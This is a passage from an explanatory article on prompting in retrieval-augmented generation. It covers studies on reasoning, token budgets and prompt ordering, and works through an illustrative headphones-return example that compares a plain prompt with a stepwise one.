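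*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found this kind of reversal in German-language retrieval. Its agent answered questions about the fictional world of a German role-playing game, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. The world is obscure enough that the model scored close to the minimum without retrieval.

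On 585 questions that a single passage could answer, the model scored highest with reasoning switched off, at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.72 when it reasoned freely. On 30 multi-hop questions, the model with reasoning off tied for the lowest score among the retrieval set-ups (2.78, compared with 3.01).

Hauck and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise when one passage holds the answer. They also report that the language model grading the single-passage answers tended to rate longer ones lower. This may explain part of the lead for answers without reasoning, which were the shortest, at 64 words on average. People graded the multi-hop answers, but 30 questions are too few to tell whether a difference of 0.23 is real. The study tested only one model, and its top score overstates the support for turning reasoning off for simple lookups.

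Extra steps also need a large enough token budget. Nolasque and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini, a model from March 2026, 1,000 financial questions that each required at least two calculations. One system searched once and answered in one call. The other planned its searches, wrote an answer, had software check it, and could try again if the budget allowed. Both systems had the same token budget, in which an input token counted as about a sixth of an output token because it costs less.

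| Budget in tokens | One call | Plan, check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, the planning step used up the budget before the system could write an answer. From 1,500 tokens on, the stepwise system led the single call by 3 to 5 points, even when the budget allowed only one search query and one answer. Better planned searches therefore probably explain much of the advantage, while checking and repairing probably contribute less. A larger budget helped far more than the steps did, raising the single call's score by about 22 points, mainly because it could include more retrieved text.

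Models that already reason before answering have less to gain from being told to. In the chemistry tests of Astaraki and colleagues, that instruction helped GPT-4o more than twice as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, partly because Claude had fewer errors left to fix. Claude still gained nearly 10 points. Telling such models what to check, such as the exceptions to a rule, may be more useful than telling them to think step by step.

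### Where to put the documents and the question

A model processes each token using only the text up to that point. Putting the question before the documents therefore lets the model use it while processing them, and repeating the question afterward places it right next to the answer. The repetition adds a few tokens to the prompt.

The plain prompt in the eight-method comparison puts the instruction first, then the documents, then the question. The medical and mathematical prompts in *RAG+* put the documents between a short introduction and the detailed instructions, and also end with the question. These studies kept the order fixed, so their results don't show how much the order matters. Pandey's small model did worse when the passages came after the question, but that prompt also lacked instructions.

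In an agent's context, the customer's question comes early and search results accumulate after it. The software can repeat the question and the steps after the latest result to keep them near the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did with the instruction that named the authoritative report.

### The headphones question with two prompts

The following example is an illustration, not a result. Suppose the agent has opened both returns policies, and the shop has marked the outdated one "not valid after 1 January". A plain prompt might be:

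> Answer the customer's question using the documents below.
> **Documents:** [current returns policy] [earlier returns policy]
> **Question:** I bought headphones on 20 March and have opened the box. Can I return them? Today is 15 April.

A stepwise prompt would keep the same documents and question, and add:

> Before you answer, write down:
> 1. every sentence in the documents that allows, limits or excludes returns, copied word for word, with the name of the document;
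> 2. for each document, whether it is in force today, and the words that show this;
> 3. for each rule in force, its conditions, and beside each condition the fact about this customer that meets it, or "not stated";
> 4. which rule decides the case. An exception takes priority over a general rule.
>
> Then answer the customer in two sentences.

| Step | What the model would have to write | Mistake it targets |
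|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 30-day rule, the exception for opened audio goods, and the old 14-day rule | Overlooking the exception |
| 2 | The current policy is in force; the earlier one is "not valid after 1 January" | Turning the customer away as too late |
| 3 | 26 days have passed, so the 30-day limit is met; headphones are audio goods; the customer has opened the box | Not connecting headphones with audio goods |
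| 4 | The exception decides the case | Promising a refund under the general rule |
| Answer | The shop can exchange the headphones until 19 April but can't refund them | |

The third step matters most here because it makes the model write down whether headphones are audio goods. Almost any model knows that they are, but the plain prompt doesn't include the question. The second step works only because the shop has marked the outdated policy; otherwise the model would have to guess which one that was.

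A strong model would probably answer this question correctly with the plain prompt, and then the steps would only add cost and delay. They are more likely to help when the customer asks about ordering two pairs and returning one, because the customer doesn't mention opened boxes. The third step would have the model write "opened" as a condition and look for a matching fact. The model might still write "not stated" instead of working out that trying headphones at home means opening them, so the shop could add an instruction to consider what the customer's plan involves.

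The steps would also get in the way of other requests, for example by listing returns rules for a customer who asks about battery life. The software should add them only when the request concerns a return. To find out whether the steps are worth keeping, the shop could run the prompt with and without them on past requests and count the answers they fix separately from those they break.
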